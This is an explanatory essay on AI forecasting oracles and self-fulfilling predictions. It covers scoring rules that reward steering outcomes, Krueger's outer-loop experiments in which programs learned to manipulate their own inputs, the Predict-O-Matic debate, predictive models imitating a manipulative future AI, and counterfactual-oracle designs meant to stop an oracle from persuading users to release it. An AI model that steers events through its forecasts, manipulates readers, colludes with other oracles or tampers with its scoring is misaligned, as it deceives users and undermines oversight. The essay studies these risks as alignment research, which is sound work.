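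The upward bend also gives the oracle a reason to prefer some accurate forecasts to others. A self-consistent forecast that lies between two others, like 60% on the bank-run curve, can never have the highest score of the three. The quadratic score treats 10% and 90% equally, but other proper rules don't. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of one point whenever there is no run. The rule is still proper, because the bonus wouldn't affect what the oracle should announce if forecasts had no influence. But on the bank-run curve, the best announcement becomes about 2.5%, and a run is then only about 8% likely.

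That solution requires the developer to decide which outcome is better for every question anyone asks, which is simple for a bank run but much harder for the arrival of a powerful AI system. Hudson notes that specifying such preferences is a notoriously difficult part of making AI safe, and that symmetric rules avoid the need to do so by treating all outcomes alike.

### How far the best answer can be from an accurate one

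Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, then with probability 1 no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 100% is the best-scoring report. The theorem covers all sufficiently smooth, strictly proper scoring rules and any number of outcomes, but the best-scoring report may still be very close to a self-consistent one.

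For two outcomes, a formula gives the size of the error. Let g be the slope of the honest-score curve and g′ the rate at which that slope changes. If the best report p lies strictly between 0 and 100%, then

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p)

Here f′(p) measures how strongly people react to a small change in the forecast, g measures how much the oracle gains from a more extreme outcome, and g′ measures how sharply the rule penalizes a false report. For the quadratic score, g/g′ is p − ½. The earlier coin model fits this formula. Its slope was 0.25 and its best prediction was 90%, so the error is 0.25 × 0.4, or ten percentage points.

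If the slope of the reaction function is at most L in absolute value, the error is at most L/2 under the quadratic score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic one. For example, if changing the forecast moves the true chance by at most a tenth as much, the error is at most five percentage points under the quadratic score and about two under the logarithmic one. These limits also apply when the best report is 0% or 100%.

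The best report can be much further from the self-consistent forecast than from the truth. When L is below 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and its distance from the best report is at most the report's error divided by 1 − L. As L approaches 1, the bound becomes too loose to be useful. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a curve whose only self-consistent forecast is 80%. Announcing 0% makes the true chance 2.4% and gets a quadratic score of 0.952, while announcing 80% gets only 0.68.

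This undermines the plan of consulting an oracle only when there is a single accurate answer and that answer is desirable. Even if a developer checked both conditions correctly, a score-maximising oracle could still give a different answer and bring about a different outcome.

### Simulated oracles

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated oracles rewarded with the quadratic score to see how large the errors might be in practice. For two outcomes, they used straight-line reaction functions with slopes between 0 and 1. The worst errors matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of 0.5. With a slope of 0.25, for example, an oracle whose self-consistent forecast is 83.3% does best by announcing 100%, which makes the true chance 87.5%. At slopes above 0.5, the worst error shrank, partly because an oracle can't announce more than 100%.

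They then generated 1,000 random reaction functions for questions with five possible outcomes, and dropped 52 that took longer than two minutes to solve, leaving 948. On average, the best report was 0.100 from the true probabilities and 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of five probabilities. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.10, and moving eleven gives about 0.15.

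A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. They tended to be larger when the self-consistent forecast gave the outcomes very unequal chances, and this inequality mattered somewhat more than the strength of the oracle's influence.

The random functions gave the oracle a lot of influence. The line fitted to the results suggests that the strongest reaction in a typical case was more than half as large as the change in the forecast that caused it. A single forecaster rarely has that much effect, so the averages shouldn't be read as estimates for real oracles. They do show that substantial errors can occur without a specially constructed example.

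### Designing a better rule

For questions with two outcomes, a developer can make the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with a rule whose honest score grows exponentially:

honest score = e^(Kp)/K

For this rule g/g′ is 1/K at every probability, so the error is at most L/K. A larger K makes the oracle more accurate.

The drawback is that the stakes depend heavily on the true chance. The bank-run curve has a maximum slope of about 1.245, so guaranteeing an error of no more than five percentage points requires a K of about 25. The same misreport then lowers the oracle's expected score about 450 million times as much when the true chance is 90% as when it is 10%. No one could pay a human forecaster on that scale, and an AI trained with such a rule might learn almost nothing about the probabilities where little is at stake. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the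 stakes vary exponentially under every rule with a similarly strong guarantee.

Even this rule doesn't prevent the bank run. It rewards high probabilities more, so the oracle's best announcement is about 94%, which makes a run 92.5% likely. The opposite rule, which rewards low probabilities more, would lead it to announce about 8%. Both announcements are nearly accurate, so the developer's choice of rule determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

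With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given steepness. Suppose a bank may survive, fail or need a rescue. The possible forecasts form a triangle, and the honest score is a surface above it. An oracle can shift its report along a contour line, where the honest score stays the same. If people's reaction to that shift moves the real probabilities uphill, the oracle gains by misreporting. Some reaction function makes this worthwhile whatever the shape of the surface.

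The unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the oracle's influence, but in the proof it is only about 1.3% of the maximum slope when influence is weak. The theorem rules out a perfect solution, but a rule much better than the quadratic score might still exist.

Another approach is to stop paying the oracle for predictability. The quadratic score punishes both inaccuracy and chance, and Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the part due to chance and removing it. If the oracle announces p for n comparable events and a share r of them happen, its penalty is

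(p − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

On average, this penalty equals the squared gap between the announced chance and the true chance. On the bank-run curve, the expected penalty is zero for announcing 10%, 60% or 90%, and about 0.003 for announcing that a run is certain. The method needs at least two comparable events that follow the same forecast, so it can't score a one-off question such as whether AI will reach some capability by 2030. It also gives the oracle no reason to prefer a forecast that probably saves the bank over one that probably ruins it.

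Asking for a separate prediction for each possible response doesn't remove the incentive either. Suppose a company will choose whichever of two projects looks more likely to succeed, and the true chances are 50% and 25%. If the oracle reports both honestly, the company picks the first project and the oracle's expected quadratic score is 0.5. If the oracle claims that the first has a 20% chance, the company picks the second, so it never tests the false claim, and the expected score rises to 0.625. Boeken and colleagues proved that no ordinary scoring rule, except trivial ones, rewards accuracy in every situation of this general kind. Hudson proposes making two or more oracles compete for a fixed total score, so that none gains from an easier question.

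### Holding the outcome fixed

A score-maximising oracle chooses its report partly for the report's effect on the outcome. If it instead treated the outcome as given, it would have no reason to exaggerate. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe an oracle with two parts. One part picks the report that scores best given the current estimate of the true chance, and the other updates that estimate given the report. Both parts can stop adjusting only when the forecast is self-consistent.

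The difference shows up in how the score changes when the report rises slightly. For the quadratic score, the rate of change is

4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2) f′(p)

The first term is the incentive to move the report towards the true chance, and the second is the incentive to change the true chance itself. When the oracle announces 70% on the bank-run curve, the first term is 0.07 and the second is 0.90, so almost all of the incentive to raise the forecast comes from its effect on the true chance. At 90% the first term is zero because the forecast is accurate, but the second is 1.02, so the oracle still has an incentive to raise its forecast.

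Holding the outcome fixed removes the second term. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, because it stops the calculation from tracing the report's effect on the world. Repeated retraining does something similar, since each round fits the report to outcomes that have already happened.

Developers leave out the second term if they adjust an oracle according to how a slightly different report would have scored on the result that occurred. If they instead try many reports and reinforce those that scored well, they include it, because reports that made events predictable will have earned higher scores. Treutlein and Hudson warn that the term can also enter indirectly, for example when developers test several training procedures and keep the one with the best total score.

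A no-regret learner can also learn to make accurate forecasts if regret is defined the right way. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the oracle with an expert who knows the true chance after each announcement, and they score both on the outcomes that the oracle's announcements produced. They prove, under some technical conditions, that the oracle's average regret falls to zero exactly when its average error does. An oracle that always announces that a run is certain scores 0.892, but the expert would announce 94.6% and score about 0.898, so the oracle's average regret never falls to zero. An oracle that always announces 10% scores only 0.82 but has no regret, because nobody could have predicted those outcomes better. If the expert were scored on the outcomes its own announcements would have caused, the incentive to steer would return.

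A prediction market can also produce a nearly self-consistent forecast if each trader holds a small share of the capital. In the model that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the public reacts to an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by each trader's capital. A trader with 1% of the capital therefore has 1% of the influence, and the limit on that trader's error is a hundred times smaller than for a single oracle. On the bank-run curve, the limit falls from about 62 percentage points to 0.6.

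One large trader can make the market average wrong, even though the small traders will still predict the outcome accurately. Readers would then do better to follow the small traders instead of the average. If everyone did that, the small traders' forecasts would start to influence the outcome, and the model would no longer apply.

### Which accurate forecast?

An honest oracle for the bank could announce 10%, 60% or 90%. Holding the outcome fixed ensures that its forecast is accurate once the process settles, but gives it no reason to settle on the forecast that saves the bank. With retraining, the result depends on the starting point, so an oracle that first announces 65% ends up at 90%. In a market of small traders, each trader does best by matching the chance that the others' forecasts produce, and the market could settle near 90% although everyone would have preferred 10%. A no-regret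 learner could alternate between 10% and 90%.

Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than maximising the score, because the oracle doesn't select an outcome to serve a goal of its own. That seems right, particularly for a very capable oracle that could search through many answers for the one with the most useful effect. But depositors lose just as much in a run that an oracle causes by accident. A developer who knew the reaction function could start the oracle below 60% and let it settle at 10%, but would then be choosing the outcome for the depositors. Without knowing the function, the developer couldn't tell which starting points were safe. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence.

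## Whether trained predictors learn to steer

A scoring rule affects an oracle only through training, when developers use the scores to adjust its parameters. An oracle could therefore be scored by a rule that rewards steering and never learn to steer. Whether it learns depends on whether people read its answers before the events that decide the scores, and whether training then favours the answers whose effects on those events most improved the scores.

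### Where influence can feed back

One way for the newspaper to train its bank-run AI is to use only old records of banks. The AI's answers can't change those records, so, as Treutlein and Hudson note, steering brings no advantage in training. But training doesn't discourage steering either, because the records contain no case where an answer could have affected a bank. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats whether such an AI would steer as a question of generalisation, meaning how a system behaves in situations unlike its training.

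On the old records, a predictor would earn the same score whether its rule was to announce the estimated probability or to announce whatever will score best after people react. The two rules differ only once the newspaper starts printing the answers. Hudson and Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think training may well produce the first rule because it is simpler. Both rules need an estimate of the probabilities, but the second needs a further calculation that made no difference in training. This is a reasonable guess about a system trained only to predict, but it is less convincing for a chatbot that developers have also trained to plan and carry out long tasks, since that system may already be able to do the extra calculation easily.

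If the newspaper retrains the AI every year on recent banks, its earlier answers affect the data. Retraining still doesn't reward exaggeration, because it only fits the forecast to what happened.

The newspaper might instead try a different version of the AI in each of several cities and keep the most accurate one. Because their training differed, one version might announce a 10% chance of a run and another might announce that a run is certain. On the bank-run curve, the second version has the better expected score, 0.892 against 0.820, so the newspaper will tend to keep it, even though its training didn't reward it for causing runs. Each version would need to answer more than 300 questions before a gap of that size stood out clearly from chance. But selection works without a clear gap, because a slight advantage adds up over many rounds.

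Reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earned high rewards more likely, can also reward steering if the newspaper prints each answer before the outcome occurs. The newspaper can avoid this by training the AI on questions whose outcomes are already settled but unknown to the AI.

Rewarding an oracle for its total score over many questions creates another problem, because its answers can affect what people ask next. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle that maximises total accuracy gains from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises total error gains if people stop asking.

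### Krueger's experiments with an outer loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested what happens when developers select among versions of a program. In their first task, the program predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected error at that step. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier to predict.

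Ordinary training adjusts the program after each step according to that step's error. It ignores any benefit at the next step, so the program learned to predict zero. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among programs while they learn. Their method, population-based training, runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A program that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier numbers to predict next and scored better, so the method copied it. With large populations, the programs often ended up making this bad prediction.

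The second task is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. A program that always defects therefore averages −0.5, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Krueger and colleagues rewarded the programs only for the current step, so the programs should have defected, and without an outer loop they almost always did. With population-based training and a large population, they often cooperated. Cooperating in this task is a form of steering, because the program gives up reward now to improve the situation it will face later.

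This can also happen without an outer loop. In another version of the task, the program kept a running estimate of how much each move earned, and in three of five runs it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. A program that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating one step ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards, and the program can wrongly attribute those rewards to its current move.

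The third experiment simulated a news site. Showing simulated users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. With the outer loop, the program's predictions of clicks improved sooner, but the program also changed users' interests faster and further. Among programs that were less than 60% accurate, the outer loop produced less change than ordinary training, which suggests only fairly good predictors could exploit the effect. Krueger and colleagues built these reactions into the simulation, so it can't show how much real readers would change.

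They also proposed a remedy, context swapping, which rotates the programs through separate copies of the environment. When a program makes the next step easier, a competing program then gets the benefit. In the two small tasks, this reduced steering to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, though in one setting programs still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. It did not work well on the simulated news site. It would be hard even to try with forecasts about AI, because it requires several economies that don't affect one another.

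The experiments show that a change in the training procedure can produce steering even when the measure of success stays the same. The programs were tiny by present standards, and the one in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, so we can't estimate from these results how often large language models would learn to steer.

### The Predict-O-Matic argument

In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski published a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a company whose machine makes predictions and learns from its errors. The characters disagree about whether it will start to manipulate events. The most worrying argument in the story can be set out as four premises:

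1. People act on the machine's predictions.
2. The company keeps training the machine on what happens afterwards.
3. Several ways of predicting compete inside the machine, and each gains influence when it does better than the others.
4. A component that can affect events does best by causing something the others did not expect.

If all four are true, the machine will come to favour predictions that cause surprising events, even though the company only wanted accuracy. The story's economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader who has bet on an unlikely event has a reason to make it happen.

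The fourth premise depends on how much of the final answer a component controls. Suppose one component always gives a bank run a 10% chance and another always gives it 90%. The newspaper prints their weighted average, and after each case the machine multiplies each component's weight by the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The ratio of the second component's weight to the first's is multiplied by nine after a run and divided by nine if the bank survives.

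If the steering component starts with 5% of the weight, it raises the printed forecast from 10% to 14%, and a run has a 12% chance according to the bank-run curve. The component will probably lose most of its small influence. If it starts with 60%, the printed forecast is 58% and a run has a 57.5% chance. A single run would raise its share of the weight to 93%, and the newspaper would then print forecasts of about 85%, which would be nearly accurate. In this example, steering is likely to increase a component's influence only if the component already has a lot of it.

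The story's mathematician objects that the machine learns by moving its answers towards the ones it should have given. Like yearly retraining, this method doesn't search for the answer with the most useful effect.

*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) offered the prize for a clear account of how a predictor could go wrong if it treated itself like any other object. Such a predictor might have information about a machine called Predict-O-Matic without connecting that information to the answer it was about to give. Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models, and that a model that used the same machinery to make predictions and to model itself would be simpler than one that stored the information twice. Lukas Finnveden argued that predictors that made the connection would win if the company training them scored them on events that followed their predictions.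 John_Maxwell thought this sounded more like reinforcement learning, which the post was not about. Much of their disagreement was therefore about which training method the company would use.

Vanessa Kosoy replied with an example in which influence builds up without any self-knowledge. Predicting A makes A happen 99% of the time, and predicting B makes B happen every time. The machine assumes that its predictions change nothing, and predicts A as often as it has seen A happen. A's share then falls slightly with each round, until in the long run the machine predicts only B. But for A's share to halve on average, the machine would need about a million trillion trillion times as many observations as it had at the start. If predicting A made A happen only half the time, it would need only four times its starting number. So a small asymmetry may not matter in practice, even if it determines the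 eventual result.

### Does careful training solve the problem?

Developers can be careful about credit assignment, meaning what training rewards a prediction for. If nobody reads a prediction before the event, it can't have caused the event, and training can't reward it for doing so. This removes the incentive found in Krueger's experiments, provided that secrecy covers everything relevant. For example, hiding one forecast about a bank achieves little if a newspaper prints the AI's answer to nearly the same question.

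A sufficiently capable system could discover self-fulfilling answers by reasoning, without practice. An economics student can learn how a rumour ruins a bank without starting one, and a system that has read the same textbooks presumably could too. But to steer events, the system would also have to choose its answers for their effects, and knowing how to cause a bank run doesn't give it a reason to cause one. Careful credit assignment prevents forecasting scores from teaching it to choose answers this way, but other training might teach it to, for example if developers also reward the system for achieving goals in the world.

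A system could also give self-fulfilling answers without any such goal, because it searches for a coherent continuation of events. Imagine a language model that predicts next month by drafting an account of it and revising whatever looks implausible. In the account, a bank's customers are about to consult a forecaster with an excellent record. The model would revise a draft where the forecaster says the bank is safe and it then collapses, because this forecaster is usually right. It would also revise a draft where the forecaster warns of a run and the customers do nothing. It would keep the drafts where the forecast and the outcome agree.

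If the model then publishes the forecast from a surviving draft, the forecast may cause the run it describes. The model only has to predict that people will consult a forecaster they trust, without recognising itself as that forecaster. The search discards answers that would prove false once announced, and which of the remaining answers it reaches may depend on where it started, not on any preference for runs over calm months. This seems a more likely route to self-fulfilling forecasts than a hidden wish to manipulate people, though it requires a forecaster influential enough to be included in the model's account of events.

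### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as expert humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus contest, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the professionals still finished above every individual bot in the 2026 contest.

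de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a similar result on another test, ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in July that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

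These forecasters are usually general models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides them through a long research process. Some already trade on markets. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes one founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another whose system was beating the stock market by 25%.

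Developers who test different prompts and research tools and keep the ones that produce the best forecasts are running an outer loop, much as Krueger and colleagues did. But such a loop can reward steering only if the forecasts affect events, and a bot's tournament entry probably has almost no effect. In the earlier coin example, the best exaggeration lowered the squared error by about 0.009. If each percentage point added to the forecast raised the true chance by 0.01 points instead of 0.25, the best exaggeration would lower the error by only about 0.000004. A developer comparing two versions would need more than ten billion questions to detect that difference.

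An AI trader can have more influence, because its purchases move a price that other people read as a forecast. It also earns profits rather than accuracy scores, so if it holds a contract that pays out when a company fails, it gains from the failure whatever it predicted. Still, a $2 million account is small in an industry that Alexander values in the billions.

One underlying model could have much more influence than any single product. Wilson's contest included 274 bots, and if most such bots run on a few general models, someone who consults five of them may get much the same judgement five times. A shared tendency to predict fast AI progress could then reach many investors at once. Training would reward that influence only if the company that makes the model used the results of published forecasts to improve it, though the forecasts could move events even without that feedback.

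### Predicting a future that contains powerful AI

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a more ambitious use of predictive models, in which researchers would give a model evidence about a situation and ask it to predict a document from that situation. For example, they might ask for an AI safety paper written several years in the future and use its ideas now.

To predict a document well, a model has to consider who probably wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, whose players would have been human in 1990 but almost certainly AI in 2022. When they had the older model GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, the article ended with "This article was written by an AI writer."

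The most likely author of the predicted text may be an AI that is trying to manipulate its readers. An accurate prediction of what it would write could then manipulate them too, even if the predicting model had no such aim. The model would not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust a human who was doing their best to imitate a malicious superintelligence.

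Asking for something very unlikely makes this worse. Suppose a model gives a 0.1% chance that humans will write a complete solution to AI safety within a year, and a 0.5% chance that a hidden, malicious AI will publish a convincing fake. If researchers ask the model to assume that such a paper exists, the chance that it is fake rises to about 83%. If they ask for a more modest paper, which humans have a 20% chance of writing, the chance that it is fake is only about 2.4%. But researchers who requested 50 such papers would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one fake, if the risks were independent.

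Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking for work that humans could plausibly have done, or asking about worlds where powerful AI is less likely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. Neither approach removes the chance that a malicious AI already exists and has faked the evidence. They also note that asking about the future is safest if that future was going to be safe anyway, so the method is least helpful when the future is dangerous, which is when people most need it.

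Self-fulfilling forecasts add a separate problem, even if every AI in the predicted future is harmless. To predict AI capabilities in 2030, a model has to predict what other forecasters will publish before then and how companies will respond. Companies may also respond to the model's own answer, and the other forecasters may be AI systems trying to predict that answer. If the model looks for the answer that will prove most accurate, it has an incentive to favour a predictable future over a good one, and Hubinger and colleagues observe that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

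People would refuse to carry out a plan if the model predicted that it would end in disaster, which rules out some bad self-fulfilling answers. But this safeguard favours futures that look good to the people reading the forecast, who may judge complicated futures poorly. It also fails when each person gains by acting on bad news, as depositors do in a bank run.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it is probably necessary to ask only about worlds with no powerful AI. Such questions might still produce useful safety research, but they can't reveal when powerful AI will arrive.

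## Oracles that predict a world in which no one reads the answer

Instead of asking an oracle about a world without powerful AI, a developer can ask about a world that differs from ours only in that nobody reads the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system that answers such questions a counterfactual oracle. They designed it for the worst case, in which the oracle is far more intelligent than its users and could earn the highest possible reward by persuading them to release it.

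### How hiding some answers removes the incentive

If the newspaper used this design for its bank-run forecasts, each question would go through four steps.

1. The oracle gives the chance of a run, and nobody can see the answer yet.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer permanently. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. It might happen one time in ten.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the newspaper print the answer.
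4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see whether the bank suffers a run, then rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the result, o is the oracle's answer and S is the scoring rule. Only the hidden answers count, and a hidden answer can't affect the result because it has no readers. That is the condition under which a proper scoring rule makes honesty pay best. The oracle earns most by giving the chance of a run when nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its reward is already fixed at zero when they see the answer.

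An oracle scored in the ordinary way did best on the bank-run curve by announcing that a run was certain, which earned a score of 0.892. Suppose a run has a 40% chance when the forecast is hidden and nobody reads it. In those cases, announcing a certain run earns −0.2 on average, while announcing 40% earns 0.52.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by mapping what affects the reward. The actual world, where people read the answer, doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world. The argument assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the random device or the scoring system, and that it cares only about its reward for the current question.

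### A short list of allowed answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". A single word almost certainly couldn't persuade someone to release a dangerous system, whereas a long message could.

The list doesn't remove the incentive to steer, because people read every answer and the reward depends on what happens next. Suppose the oracle must name the company whose shares will do best this week. With n companies on the list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of

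(n − rank)/(n − 1)

so the oracle earns 1 if its choice comes first and 0 if it comes last. If investors buy whatever it names, it may do best by naming the company whose price is easiest to push up. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. On the bank-run curve, an oracle that could say only "10%" or "90%" would earn 0.82 either way, and nothing in the design would make it prefer the answer that saves the bank.

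Combining several such oracles can also bring back the danger of persuasive messages. A developer who considers any of 32 answers safe might have two oracles each supply half of a longer answer, which allows 1,024 combinations. If the first oracle can't receive its reward until the second has answered, the two could produce a dangerous message together.

### Predicting a number

In 2019, Armstrong compared the designs in a simulation. Each oracle predicted a number between −5 and 5 and tried to minimise its squared error, but publishing the prediction affected the result. Predictions of −2 and 4 were self-consistent. Armstrong also included a "cheating" answer, 2.5, to represent an oracle that gets a perfect score by hacking the system or tricking people.

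| Oracle | Method | Prediction it settled on | Average squared error once published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | Averages all past results | 4 in 69% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | Tries 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 or −3 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Tries 101 numbers and keeps the best | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Averages only the results after erasures | 1 | 2 |

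One time in ten, an erasure replaced the published prediction with 0, which made the average result 1. The counterfactual oracle therefore learned to predict 1. The cheating answer did not help it, because that answer worked only if published. But the oracle's prediction was wrong once published, because announcing 1 raised the average result to 2.

The design also works without rewards. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a system that predicts the next item in a series of observations. Its records include a mark wherever an erasure occurred, and its developers always ask it to predict as if that mark had just appeared. They can also ask for a prediction without the mark. If the two predictions differ greatly, publishing the prediction is likely to affect the outcome.

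### What happens when people read the answer

On the bank-run curve, the counterfactual oracle announces 40%. Once people read that, the chance of a run becomes

f(0.4) = 0.4 − 1.5 × 0.3 × (−0.2) × (−0.5) = 0.355

The forecast is only 4.5 percentage points too high. The oracle also does not have to choose among the self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, because only one answer is correct for the world where nobody reads it.

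The result is much worse if depositors are more easily frightened. Suppose that any forecast up to 20% leaves a 5% chance of a run, while any forecast of 45% or more makes the chance 95%. Between 20% and 45%, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 3.6 points to the true chance. If a run still has a 40% chance when nobody reads a forecast, the oracle announces 40%, and the chance rises to 5 + 3.6 × 20 = 77%. The oracle had no incentive to cause a run, but publishing its honest answer nearly doubled the chance of one. A forecast of 5% would also have been accurate, and a run would have been very unlikely.

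Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The self-consistent prediction for that company, which would come true if published, was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden but not when they were published.

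### The wrong world

Heitzig objects that anyone who has read the answer knows that its premise, that no one reads it, is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the oracle has made a prediction about a different world from the reader's. In his startup example, the founder has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, but announcing 40% lowers the chance to about 31%.

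This hardly matters for an oracle with little influence. *Predicting perverse donors* points out that we expect similar outcomes with and without a prediction only because we assume the prediction won't change behaviour much. But such an oracle also has little to gain from steering. The design is therefore likely to be least accurate when the oracle has a lot of influence, which is also when we most need the protection it offers.

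Readers sometimes need to know what would happen if no one read the prediction. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk of illness is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors give stronger treatment when the predicted risk is higher, a self-consistent prediction might be 30%, because doctors who see that figure give a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The prediction is accurate, but it leads to too little treatment. The doctor needs to know that the risk is 50% without treatment.

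Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a medical version of erasure. Their main example is a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk, so a new score based on those women's records would underestimate the danger. The researchers suggest withholding the score for a randomly chosen group of women, so that doctors treat them as they would if it didn't exist, and using that group's records to update the score.

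The women in this group lose the benefit of the score, but too small a group would make the next score inaccurate for everyone. Under some simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total harm need only grow as the two-thirds power of the population. A thousand times as many patients would mean about a hundred times the total harm, or a tenth as much per patient.

Warnings about other dangers work the same way. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want its predictions to be self-defeating. A forecast that a dam has a 30% chance of failing if nobody acts on it is useful because engineers who read the forecast can repair the dam.

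### Several oracles at once

Hiding one oracle's answer does little good if people can read another's. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to ask a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle might predict that they will, and its forecast would then describe a world where people act on the second oracle's answer.

Rubi and Johannes show that oracles belonging to different companies can cause the same problem without anyone breaking this rule. In their example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for the effect of the other's, so their answers can settle only on a self-consistent forecast.

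Suppose two newspapers use such oracles to predict the same kind of bank run. When the first newspaper hides its answer, depositors still read the second's, so the first oracle learns to predict the chance of a run given the second's forecast. The second learns from the first in the same way. On the bank-run curve, this has the same effect as repeatedly correcting and republishing a forecast. If both oracles start at 65%, they drift to 90%, although each was supposed to predict a world without its influence.

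The newspapers could prevent this by hiding their answers at the same time and training only on those cases. If two newspapers each hid one answer in ten independently, both answers would be hidden only one time in a hundred. With ten newspapers, all the answers would be hidden only one time in ten billion. The newspapers would therefore have to share a random device to decide when to hide their answers, which competitors might be reluctant to do.

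Rubi and Johannes consider other imaginary worlds. If the oracle predicts a world where it doesn't exist, people in that world may build another one. If it predicts a world where nobody can build oracles, that world may be too different from ours for the prediction to be useful, and nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict it. A third option is to predict what would happen if people read a very simple program's answer instead of the oracle's. For example, if the program always announced 50%, the oracle for the bank-run curve would announce 47.6%. This gives a single answer without circularity, but the developer has to choose the program.

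### Learning from hidden answers

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) explains the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. The oracle keeps learning while people use it, but only from randomly chosen questions whose answers no one sees. These questions are chosen after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't treat them differently from the rest. This is an advantage over training only on old records, which may differ from the questions people ask now.

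The main drawback is that each hidden answer is withheld from someone who wanted it. If the oracle needs results from 400 hidden answers to learn something, it has to answer about 4,000 questions when one answer in ten is hidden, and about 40,000 when one in a hundred is. Participants in the discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* suggested training the oracle on existing data first and then using hidden answers to keep it up to date. They also discussed whether a long series of zero rewards for published answers might confuse a learning system. Skipping the update whenever an answer is published would avoid this.

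The events also have to take place even though nobody has read the answer. If doctors ask whether a new treatment will work, they must sometimes test it without seeing the prediction, or the oracle will never learn from the result. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by having the oracle calculate what would happen if its users saw a blank screen. But the oracle then has to predict how they would react to something they have never seen. It might learn from occasions when they received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them as little as a blank screen.

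Wei Dai thinks it is misleading to call the design safe without qualification. Training might produce a system with some goal other than predicting the hidden cases. The oracle might also predict that a hostile AI or government will take control of its scoring system, and give answers that serve that AI or government. Hiding answers from readers doesn't prevent either problem. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) credit a related idea as an inspiration for their proposed "Scientist AI", but they put more emphasis on preventing a predictor from developing preferences.

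### Questions that suit the design

The design works best for questions that come up often and whose outcomes are known within weeks or months and don't depend much on whether anyone reads the answer. It also suits warnings, if readers understand what the number means and can reduce the danger. A bank's regulator could use the 40% forecast to arrange emergency loans privately, but printing it in a newspaper might start the run.

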